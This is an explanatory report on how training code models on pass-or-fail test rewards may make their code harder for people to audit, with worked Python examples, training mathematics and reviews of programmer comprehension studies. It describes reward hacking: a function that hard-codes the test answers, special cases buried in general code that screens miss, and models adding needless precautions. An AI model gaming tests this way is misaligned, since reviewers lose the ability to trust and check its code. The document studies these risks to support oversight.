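# How training models to pass tests affects the human readability of their code

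## Legible code and training on test results

Developers commonly train large language models to write better code by reinforcement learning on test results. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard recipe. The reward depends only on what a program does when it runs, so a passing program that a colleague could check in a minute receives the same reward as one that would take an afternoon to check.

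People still read the code to audit it, looking for mistakes that the tests missed and behaviour that nobody asked for. Researchers have only recently begun to collect evidence on whether training on test results makes these audits harder, and what trade-offs preventing that would involve.

### Legibility and its neighbours

An output is legible, in the sense that matters for audits, if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error in it. This definition comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024). No experiment can try every possible error, so Kirchner and colleagues measured something weaker: how often people with limited time judged correctly whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right. Training for correct answers alone made the solutions less legible.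 For code, legibility is how reliably a person with limited time can tell from the code itself what it does and whether it is right.

Legibility in this sense requires that reviewers accept correct programs as well as reject faulty ones. A reviewer who rejects every program will never let a fault through, but that does not show the programs are legible.

Software engineers often use "legibility" in a different sense. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reserve it for visual matters such as indentation, spacing and line breaks, and use "readability" for structure and naming. Others treat the words as near synonyms, and *Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024) notes that the field has no generally accepted definition of readability. The most useful definition here is an older one by Buse and Weimer, quoted by Oliveira and colleagues,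 which describes readability as a human judgement of how easy a text is to understand. Researchers usually collect this judgement as a rating, but a reader can find a function pleasant to read and still miss what is wrong with it. Researchers disagree about how far such ratings track anything beyond opinion.

*Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) defines comprehension as a person's deliberate attempt to infer the meaning of source code, together with how well the attempt succeeds. Experimenters measure performance on tasks, such as predicting a program's output or finding a bug, by recording correct answers and time. Of the 54 studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, 45 measured correctness and 30 asked for opinions, including nine that asked for nothing else. Performance and opinions can give different results. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension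 Experiments*, point to evidence that readability and ease of comprehension do not necessarily correlate.

Comprehension is also broader than legibility. Wyrich separates what the code does from what it should do and from what its author intended. A fault is a gap between what the code does and what it should do, so someone who can trace every line but has never seen the specification may understand the program quite well but still be unable to audit it.

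The international standard for software quality, as quoted by the documentation site arc42, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently a product's intended maintainers can modify it. The 2011 edition already included a related attribute, analysability, which covers diagnosing a product for deficiencies and is fairly close to legibility. Maintainability and legibility overlap only partly. A short script with every number typed in by hand may be easy to check but tedious to extend. A large system split neatly over forty files may be slow to audit, because no single file shows what happens, even if it is easy to extend.

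### One function, written twice

A small example makes the difference concrete. A courier charges 5 euros for a parcel of up to and including 2 kg, 9 euros for a heavier parcel of up to and including 10 kg, and 20 euros for anything above that. The task is to write a function that takes a weight and returns the price. Here is a plain version:

```python
def parcel_price(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg <= 2:
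        return 5
    if weight_kg < 10:
        return 9
    return 20
```

And here is a tangled one:

```python
def parcel_price(w):
    a = w > 2
    b = a and w // 10
    return 5 + 4 * a + 11 * (b > 0)
```

The test suite checks parcels of 1, 2, 6 and 12 kg against prices of 5, 5, 9 and 20 euros. Both versions pass, but they also charge 20 euros for a parcel of exactly 10 kg, which should cost 9. The two functions return the same price for every weight, so no test that compares only prices could distinguish them.

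A reader auditing the plain version can check the code against the price list line by line. "Up to and including 2 kg" matches `<= 2`. "Up to and including 10 kg" should match `<= 10`, but the code has `< 10`. The two comparisons are two lines apart and their operators differ by one character, which also hints at a mistake. Adding the missing `=` fixes the function.

The tangled version has no such line to check. It contains the steps between prices, 4 and 11, rather than the prices 9 and 20. Instead of comparing the weight with 10, it uses `//`, which divides and discards the remainder, so `w // 10` is 0 for any parcel under 10 kg and becomes 1 at exactly 10. To find the fault, the reader has to work out what `b` holds and at which weight it stops being zero, then check that against the words "up to and including". A reader in a hurry is more likely to try a few weights, say 1, 5 and 15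 kg, get the right price each time and approve the code. An attentive programmer might well catch the fault in four lines. Fewer would catch it in a change of several hundred lines written this way, but finding out how many fewer would require experiments with programmers.

### The training loop

Training starts from a large collection of tasks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) used 10,239 Python problems, each with a written specification, sample inputs and outputs, and a set of tests, some public and some hidden. The hidden tests keep a program from being rewarded for just returning the sample answers.

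For each task, the model writes several programs. The model being trained is called the "policy", a probability distribution over the programs it may write, so its attempts at the same task differ. *Rate or Fate?* drew 8 programs per task, and Li and colleagues drew 16. The reward is usually 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. Some developers instead use the fraction of tests passed, so that the model has something to learn from on hard tasks where no attempt succeeds. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three base models and found no reliable gain from using the fraction, which also tended to reinforce programs that were merely fitted to the test suite. Both rewards depend only on test results.

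Training then uses the rewards to update the model. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each program with the others written for the same task. If the rewards in the group are $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, program $i$ receives the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In practice, implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the courier task, and only the plain and the tangled version above pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The plain and the tangled version both get the same advantage, +1.73, and the six failing programs each get −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text) in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it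 in the others. Once all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so the task no longer changes the policy, even toward tidier code.

The loop repeats with new tasks. In one run, Li and colleagues made 768 updates, each using 16 programs for each of 64 problems, for a total of 786,432 programs. The procedure never requires a person to read any of them. Developers then grade the trained model on new problems, commonly by pass@1, the share of tasks it solves with a single attempt. If the model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that task is $c/n$, or 25% in the courier example. Like the reward, this grade does not measure how readable the code is.

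The same scheme extends to models that work as agents on a whole codebase. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), the model spends a long episode repairing an application. A verifier then transfers the permitted edits to a clean copy, rebuilds it and runs tests that check the requested behaviour, designated existing functions and the limits on what the model may change. These tests cover much more than the four parcel weights did, but the reward still comes only once, at the end, from executing the code.

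### Imitation, ratings and the KL penalty

Models first learn to program by imitation. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of existing text, much of it code by human programmers, from the tokens before it. This objective treats variable names the same way as comparison signs, so the model is penalized for predicting `w` where people usually write `weight_kg`. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that matching human text token by token only indirectly trains for qualities of the whole answer, such as correctness. Models also pick up people's bad habits through imitation, such as writing tangled functions.

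In learning from human ratings, people compare whole answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This can reward readable code if the raters read the code and prefer it that way. But a rater who tries three weights on the tangled function may wrongly rate it as correct, and the reward model will learn from that rating. Tests appeal to developers largely because they cost less than human ratings and are harder to satisfy with incorrect code, but they don't evaluate the program's text. A single model may go through all three kinds of training, so its code reflects a mixture of all three.

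One common ingredient of reinforcement learning does keep a link with the earlier stages. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure behind it) charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, write it out. For each token, let $q$ be the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the current policy. The penalty is

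$$\beta \,(q - \log q - 1)$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they part. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, its purpose is stability: it stops the policy from degenerating into gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward. It has a side effect that bears on legibility. Because the reference model learned from human code, staying near it means, indirectly, staying near the way people write.

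The KL penalty can be very weak. Robeyns and Aitchison set $\beta$ to 0.001. If the policy has made a token ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the bracket comes to about 1.4 and the penalty to 0.0014, while a passing program in the courier example has an advantage of 1.73. Many recent recipes have no KL term. Li and colleagues, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) and *CUA-SWE* all omit it. *Beyond Binary* (2026) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Rate or Fate?* sets it to zero to study the effect of the reward alone. The models that these works name are open and have 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the works are an uncertain guide to what the largest developers do. Without the KL term, nothing in the objective refers to human code. The policy may still stay close to human code simply because it starts from a model that learned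 from it.

### Why people still need to read the code

Passing a test suite is a proxy for correctness. The ISO (2023) product quality standard defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results when the intended users use the product, and those users will send parcels of every weight. A tester who thinks of trying 10 kg will find the courier fault in either version, however legible the code is. Legibility matters for the cases nobody thought to test. Some of these are mistakes at boundaries, but others are deliberate. For example, a function that undercharged one particular customer would pass every test that left that customer out, but a reader could still see the customer's name in the code if the code was plain enough.

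This was already true when people wrote all the software, but AI now writes most of the new code at some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code its staff merged into its codebase, counted as lines that went into production. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. For most new code at these companies, then, reviewers cannot assume that a human author understood the code while writing it.

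Reviewers are also short of time. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck in its own work and now has a Claude model read proposed changes as well. The company later found that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed the existing checks, but a sufficiently careful reader could have found them in the code.

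The strain also appears outside AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses about 300 million recorded work events from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Less legible code could explain these results, but so could changes that were larger or contained more faults.

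## Why a reward for passing tests can make code harder to read

Training a model with a pass-or-fail reward can make its code less readable on average, even though the reward doesn't depend on readability. Readable and tangled programs may pass the tests at different rates, and training makes the model more likely to write whichever kind passes more often.

### Selection on test results

The argument is easiest to state for an idealised policy. Suppose the policy has a separate, freely adjustable probability $\pi(y)$ for every program $y$, and that training uses exact averages over all programs instead of a sample of eight or sixteen. Let $R(y)$ be a program's reward, $L(y)$ its legibility and $\bar{R}$ the policy's current mean reward. In an idealised policy-gradient step, each probability changes in proportion to the gap between the program's reward and the mean:

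$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr)$$

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how fitter types spread through a population. Multiplying both sides by $L(y)$ and adding up over all programs gives the rate at which mean legibility changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}[LR] - \mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}(L, R)$$

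Training changes how often the policy writes a given program, but not how legible that program is. Biologists apply the same rule to inherited traits. According to *The Price equation program* (2018), the mean of a trait changes by its covariance with fitness, provided the trait values themselves do not change.

Real training only approximates this. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the replicator equation to the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the same form for the continuous-time limit of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO modifies. Ordinary gradient ascent gives a similar but different form. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), the update to each option's score contains the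 option's own probability as an extra factor, so common options gain faster than rare ones. A language model also can't adjust the probability of each program independently. The covariance therefore indicates the direction of change but predicts its size poorly.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the programs that the policy might write for one task fall into four groups, and $L$ is 1 for readable code and 0 for tangled code.

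| Style | Share passing | Share failing | Pass rate of the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Tangled | 0.25 | 0.15 | 62.5% |

Readable code makes up 60% of the total, passing code 55%, and code that is both 30%. The covariance is $0.30 - 0.60 \times 0.55 = -0.03$, so the readable share falls at an initial rate of 3 percentage points per unit of training time. The fall slows as failing programs disappear. Once everything passes, the readable share is $0.30 / 0.55$, or 54.5%, down from 60%.

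With yes-or-no labels, the covariance equals $s(1-s)(p_r - p_t)$, where $s$ is the readable share and $p_r$ and $p_t$ are the pass rates of readable and tangled code. Its sign depends only on which style passes more often. Suppose instead that 45% of the code were readable and passing, 15% readable and failing, 15% tangled and passing, and 25% tangled and failing. Readable code would pass 75% of the time and tangled code 37.5%. The covariance would be +0.09, and the same reward would raise the readable share from 60% to 75%.

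The mathematics does not determine whether clear code usually passes tests more often or less often. It may well pass more often, because a model writes each token with its earlier tokens in view, and `weight_kg` is a better reminder of what a variable holds than `w`. But some kinds of clutter help a program pass its tests. Whether clarity helps or hurts could easily differ between tasks and between models.

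### What the ideal case leaves unchanged

Adding a KL penalty of weight $b$ (the $\beta$ of the earlier formula) gives the policy a definite end point. Training now maximises the expected reward minus $b$ times the divergence from the starting distribution $\pi_0$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, yields

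$$R(y) - b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/b}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which researchers training language models largely rediscovered.

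With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing program by $e^{1/b}$ and leaves the weight of every failing one alone. Two passing programs get the same factor, so the ratio between them stays exactly what it was. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its failing outputs removed. For the first set of shares above, the optimum looks like this:

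| Penalty weight $b$ | Share passing | Readable share of all code | Readable share of passing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The table also covers idealised training without a penalty. Under the replicator equation, the probability of $y$ after time $t$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{tR(y)}$, so stopping at time $t$ has the same effect as training to the end with $b = 1/t$.

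The last column matters most for audits, since reviewers mostly read code that has already passed its tests. In the ideal case, they would find the same mix of styles after training as before. The readable share of all code falls only because training removes failing programs, and twice as many of those were readable as tangled. Selection alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect harder audits. Dang, Baek and colleagues proved a matching result in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, using a toy problem with several equally good options and one bad one. If training with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their original proportions relative to one another.

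A real model departs from this even without any quirk in the reward, because all tasks share one set of parameters. If tangled code passes more often across thousands of tasks, the model may learn to write tangled code in general, even on tasks where plain code would have passed just as well. This is an inference from how neural networks learn.

### Checks that cost nothing

Training on tests punishes a crash as severely as a wrong answer, and it charges nothing for an unnecessary line. Here is the courier function from the previous section with some protection added:

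```python
def parcel_price(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg is None:
        return 0
    try:
        weight = float(weight_kg)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return 0
    if weight <= 2:
        return 5
    if weight < 10:
        return 9
    return 20
```

This version passes the same four tests and still overcharges for a parcel of exactly 10 kg. The first check is redundant because `float(None)` raises an error that the following lines catch. The reader must read six extra lines before reaching the price list. The error handling also creates a new fault. If another part of the system loses a parcel's weight, the plain function crashes and someone investigates, whereas this version charges nothing for shipping.

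Suppose that a habit of adding such checks makes one program in a thousand pass when it would otherwise fail. The habit then adds 0.001 to the expected reward per program and loses none, so the covariance between checks and reward is small but positive. Over the 786,432 programs in the training run by Li and colleagues, the habit would turn nearly 800 failures into passes. If a rater deducted even 0.01 per program for clutter, the habit would lower the expected reward. Tests make no such deduction, so training on them should produce more guards, fallbacks and caught exceptions than the task calls for.

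Current models do add unnecessary precautions to their code. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of programming tasks built from 50 open-source repositories. The two tasks in a pair differ by one fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, for example that calls run one at a time and so cannot collide. Even when this fact was clearly visible, eight models took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Where the evidence completely ruled out the failure that the precaution guards against, the range was 12.7% to 48.7%. Of the runs with unnecessary precautions, 92.7% passed their tests, so a reward for passing tests would have rewarded nearly all of them.

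Twenty developers then rated 800 passing runs without knowing which model had produced them. Runs with unnecessary precautions scored 2.58 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.85 for the others. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with such precautions as they stood, compared with 78% of the others. These figures cover more than code, because the precautions included repeated test runs, backups and requests to confirm a settled decision, and the rating combined maintainability with running time and the corrections needed.

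Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". But they did not compare models before and after such training, so their study does not show whether training on tests caused the behaviour. Some of their results are also hard to explain as a blind habit. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of these precautions was 48.4% without the deciding fact and 24.2% with it, so the models responded to evidence, though not enough.

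Older evidence points the opposite way. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) compared model-written code with human code for the same functions and found that 43.1% of the model-written code was less robust, often because it lacked error handling or checks for missing values. Both findings can be true, because a model may guard against impossible failures and overlook likely ones, particularly if its training tests rarely included the likely ones.

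### Drift in whatever the reward leaves open

Many recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. Without it, as Dymetman points out, the pass-or-fail objective gives the same score to every policy that always passes. A policy that writes one tangled program every time scores the same as one that keeps the full variety of the starting model.

When plain and tangled programs earn the same reward for passing, chance decides which style the model learns to write. Suppose one group of eight programs happens to contain two tangled passing programs, one plain passing program and five failures. All three passing programs get the same advantage, but two of them are tangled, so the next group is more likely to contain tangled code again. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes sampled policy gradients as replicator-style selection plus random diffusion. Dang and colleagues proved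 that in their toy problem, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO end up choosing a single good option every time.

This kind of drift should reduce the variety of coding styles, and may lead to different styles in different training runs, but it doesn't inherently favor readable or unreadable code. When two styles pass the tests equally well, they earn the same reward, so a slight bias elsewhere in the training method could determine which one the model adopts.

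A small KL penalty may not prevent the collapse. A real network can only approximate the filtered model, and Dymetman uses a toy example to show how the approximation can go wrong. In the example, three of the five possible outputs are valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original mix of valid outputs. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. When $b$ is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective because the five-point gain in validity outweighs the lost variety.

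The experiments on loss of variety come mainly from mathematics. Dang and colleagues found that a small model's solutions to school problems converged on a single line of reasoning during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the variety. For code, the closest evidence concerns running speed. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on performance-critical programs with various rewards and tested it on 306 new tasks. After training for correctness alone, 36.6% of its correct programs were no faster than a simple baseline. With a reward that also counted speed, the figure was 15.0%, at a similar level of correctness. So a property left out of the reward, here speed, ended up much worse than it needed to be. It is unclear whether training for correctness made speed worse than it was before training. The untrained model's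 figure was 26.5%, but it solved only 34 of the tasks, too few for a firm comparison, and the tasks solved only after training may have been harder to speed up.

### Length bias

One of those slight biases comes from GRPO itself, which in its standard form divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token and penalizes long incorrect ones less. In the courier group from the previous section, a passing response's advantage of +1.73 comes to 0.029 per token over 60 tokens, but only 0.007 over 240. The −0.58 for a failing response is diluted in the same way. The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. In a test on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made incorrect responses substantially shorter.

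Other measurements suggest a modest effect. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of GRPO training on 100 school mathematics problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pushes from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias is stronger in a related method, GSPO, where it shortens responses.

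Taken at face value, this bias favours shorter code among programs that pass, which could mean less padding or less descriptive names like `w`. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, nevertheless lists the bias among mechanisms that plausibly contribute to verbosity. The effect on the program itself may also be small, because a response includes the model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding experiments at Meta in which, by the end of training, models generated around 9,000 tokens on easy problems and 16,000 on hard ones, most of which were likely reasoning.

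Learned reward models also have a bias towards long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of human or synthetic preferences, then compared rewards among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on general question answering, compared with 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions, the set closest to programming. On question answering, models trained with a reward for length alone won 56% of simulated comparisons against the starting model, almost as many as the 58% won by models trained with the learned reward. Models trained with both learned rewards and tests might therefore write longer code.

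Kadam notes that neither bias has been studied for its effect on code quality. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence on code length. It trained models with different mixtures of rewards, and some mixtures produced much longer outputs without greater accuracy. This shows that the choice of reward can change code length, but not whether the longer programs were harder to audit.

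### Tests that special cases can satisfy

The four courier tests would also accept this function:

```python
def parcel_price(weight_kg):
    return {1: 5, 2: 5, 6: 9, 12: 20}[weight_kg]
```

A program can pass the tests by containing only their answers. If the test suite is weak and the model can see or guess the tests, such a program earns the same reward as a real solution. Li and colleagues found programs of this kind, fitted to the test suite.

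A crude special case like this one is easy to read, and any reader can see at once that it is wrong. A special case buried in otherwise general code is a greater danger for audits. It might be one extra branch among forty that returns the expected value for one awkward input. Developers who screen out obvious cheats may make buried ones relatively more common, because only the cheats that the screen misses still earn the reward. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training with some kind of "reward-hacking blocker" while extending rewards from unit tests well beyond programming contests to everyday coding tasks. It is still conjecture that such screens leave behind cheats that are harder for people to spot.

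Better tests should reduce the reward for special-casing, because fewer wrong programs would pass. Chambon and colleagues added generated tests to a collection of contest problems, partly to catch wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the enlarged suites raised its pass@1 from 43.5% to 46.9%. They measured correctness and speed, but not readability.

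### Rewards for speed

Some developers reward speed as well as correctness. Passing programs then no longer all earn the same reward, so training can change the mix of styles among them, which it did not do in the ideal case. Suppose that in the first example tangled passing code runs slightly faster and earns 1.0, while readable passing code earns 0.9. With $b = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the ratio of tangled to readable code by $e^{(1.0-0.9)/0.1} = e$, or about 2.7, and the readable share of passing code falls from 54.5% to about 31%. With $b = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000 and almost no readable code remains. A reward gap in favour of readable code would have an equally strong effect in the other direction, but models can also game measures of readability.

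The prediction therefore depends on whether faster code is harder to read, which varies. Choosing a better library function often makes a program both faster and clearer, while packing several values into the bits of one integer can make it faster but makes it harder to read. Jing and colleagues report that their speed-trained model tends to use tighter loops, better primitives and less movement of data, which could make code either easier or harder to read.

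Rewarding speed changes the code that models write. Chambon and colleagues used such a reward to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and the share of its attempts that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, with no loss of overall correctness. They did not measure readability, so any effect on audits is a guess. A model trained this way might learn to leave out wrapper classes and other scaffolding that take time to run. That would probably make a short contest program easier to read, but in a large system it could remove the boundaries that let a reviewer check one part at a time.

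### The missing cost of later changes

Outside training, a program's tests are rarely the end of its life. Someone has to fix it, extend it or fit it to a new system. A developer choosing between two working versions would weigh something like

$$\text{value} = R_{\text{tests now}} - c \times \text{expected effort of later changes}$$

and the usual training reward sets $c$ to zero. Even the long repair episodes in *CUA-SWE* end once the tests have run. The tests penalise a repair that breaks existing functions, but not one that makes the next repair harder.

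Suppose the courier introduces a 7-euro price for parcels above 2 kg and up to 5 kg. In the plain version of the function, the programmer inserts two lines:

```python
    if weight_kg <= 5:
        return 7
```

In the tangled version, the programmer has to notice that the 4 in `4 * a` is the step from 5 to 9 euros, then split it into two steps of 2 euros, one at 2 kg and one at 5 kg. If a training episode also included this second request, the plain version would probably have a higher chance of reward, because it leaves fewer ways to get the change wrong. In the usual training setup, the episode ends before the second request, so both versions earn the same reward.

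The training recipes clearly do not account for the effort of changing code later. The claim that this omission makes code less legible is an inference, and later measurements of how agents' code grows over repeated edits cannot confirm it because they do not vary the training. Longer episodes would be the natural remedy, and if the inference is right, models trained on them should write code that is easier to change.

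In such an episode the model itself makes the later changes, so the reward would favour code that models find easy to extend. A model can reread a whole file in seconds and easily keep track of a variable called `b`, so this code could still be hard for people to check. What models find easy to extend would overlap with what people find easy to check as long as both have trouble with the same things, but developers would have no guarantee that the overlap would last as models improved.

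## What experiments with programmers show about understanding code

Training on tests could make audits harder by making a model's code more tangled, but only if people find tangled code harder to check. Since at least 1979, researchers have tested what makes code hard to understand by giving programmers different versions of a program and measuring how well they understand them. Wyrich and colleagues mapped 95 such studies, about half of them from 2015 or later. Single features, such as variable names, mostly have modest effects, and some of these effects were not found in other experiments. A few newer experiments use code written by language models. Their results are harder to interpret, since people may understand such code poorly simply because they did not write it.

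### How a comprehension experiment works

To test whether descriptive names help, a researcher might write several short functions in two versions that differ only in the names used. Programmers then do a task that requires understanding the code, and the researcher compares their answers and times for the two versions.

These experiments usually have few participants, and many are students. The median study in the mapping had 34 participants, and the smallest had five. In just over half of the studies, all the participants were students, and only nine studies included only professionals.

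The code in these experiments is also short, because participants have to understand it in one sitting. One study used snippets of 3 to 24 lines, and another considered 50 to 100 lines ideal. Researchers wrote snippets themselves in 38 studies, and only three studies used proprietary code from industry. In 15 studies, researchers made participants read line by line, for instance by disguising names and removing comments. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it removes clues that reviewers rely on at work. It is uncertain how far the results apply to a change of several hundred lines in a large system.

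The task determines which kind of understanding the experiment measures. The table lists some of the main tasks, with the number of the 95 studies that used each one and an example based on the plain courier function from the first section. A study could use more than one task.

| Task | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Which parcels cost 9 euros? |
| Predict the output | 26 | What does the function return for 10 kg? |
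| Summarise the code | 22 | What is the function for? |
| Find a fault | 7 | Which line is wrong? |
| Fix a fault | 3 | Correct that line. |
| Extend the code | 3 | Add a price for parcels up to 5 kg. |
| Judge whether the code is correct | 1 | Does the function follow the price list? |

Only one of the 95 studies asked participants to judge whether code was correct, which is the task closest to an audit. Finding a fault is similar, but unlike reviewers, the participants know there is a fault to find.

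Of the 95 studies, 70 measured correctness, often together with time. Some merge the two into a single score. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, analysed the answers of 43 students who read three Java methods, some with bugs. For each of five inputs per method, the students wrote down what the method would return and what it should return according to its documentation, which made 30 answers in all. Their score was

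$$\frac{\text{correct answers}}{30}\left(1 - \frac{\text{time}}{\text{longest time}}\right)$$

A combined score like this can hide whether a student read slowly or drew wrong conclusions. If the slowest student took 40 minutes, a student with 27 correct answers after 20 minutes and one with 18 after 10 minutes would both score 0.45, though the first would be far more useful in an audit. The slowest student scores zero however many answers are right.

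The same experiment tested how far opinions about code can be trusted. Next to each method, the students saw a made-up difficulty value, 4 out of 10 for one group and 8 for the other. The group that saw 8 rated the methods as harder, averaging a total of 20.8 out of 30 compared with 15.4, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Yet both groups had an average performance score of 0.37, so the displayed value had no measurable effect on how well the students understood the code.

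People also overestimate their own understanding. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, reused 440 judgements that 63 students and professional developers had made about 50 open-source Java methods. Readers claimed to understand the method in 69% of cases, but answered all three questions about it correctly in only 17.5%. A reviewer's belief that they understood a change is therefore weak evidence that the review was sound.

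Differences between people can easily outweigh differences between versions of the code. To deal with this, most of the mapped experiments (69) had every participant work under every condition. However, people improve with practice during the session, which can distort the comparison. Varying the order of the tasks helps, but about a third of these experiments did not do so. Another 25 gave each group a single condition, and only six of those balanced the groups for experience or skill.

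The snippets can also distort a comparison if one is longer or covers a more familiar subject. Researchers usually acknowledge such problems, but Wyrich and colleagues found that they hardly ever cite evidence on whether the problems affect results. One small experiment is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about code, particularly if nobody has repeated it.

### Names

Variable names have received more attention than any other topic in the mapping. In one of the more careful experiments, *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018) gave 72 professional C# developers six functions of 15 lines each. Three contained a semantic error, such as a wrong calculation, and three contained a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. The names were full words, abbreviations or unrelated single letters, and every developer worked with all three kinds.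 The screen showed only seven lines at a time, so the researchers could record which part of the code each developer was reading.

Developers found semantic faults 19% faster when the names in the code were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. At that rate, an audit that takes an hour with full words would take about 71 minutes with short names. The average gain was about a third of the standard deviation of individual gains, a small to medium effect. Developers were no faster with abbreviations than with single letters.

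Using full words instead of shorter names made no detectable difference to how fast developers found syntax errors, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. This suggests that full words help because of their meaning, not because they are easier to see. A comment at the top of each function explained the short names, and developers returned to it most often when the names were single letters. Short names might slow readers down more in code without such comments.

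Hofmeister and colleagues excluded developers who failed to find a fault after three attempts, so the 19% figure measures only how quickly successful readers worked. It doesn't measure whether short names make readers miss more faults, which would be worse for an audit than an eleven-minute delay.

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger, Holt and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from an experiment with 88 Java developers, which compared longer, more descriptive names with shorter, less descriptive ones. Developers found semantic errors about 14% faster with the descriptive names, but again there was no such advantage for syntax errors. The effect was clear only among the more experienced developers. If that holds generally, experiments with students may underestimate the benefit of good names.

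*Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (2017), by Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, describes four experiments in which a total of 100 participants had to fix faults in code with either abbreviated or full-word names. The type of name made no overall difference to effort, effectiveness or efficiency. This conflicts with the finding that abbreviations slow readers down, though the kind of abbreviation may explain part of the difference. Hofmeister and colleagues produced most of theirs mechanically, by keeping the first letter and the next two consonants, so that `request` became `rqs`. Programmers who choose their own abbreviations may pick ones that their colleagues recognise more easily.

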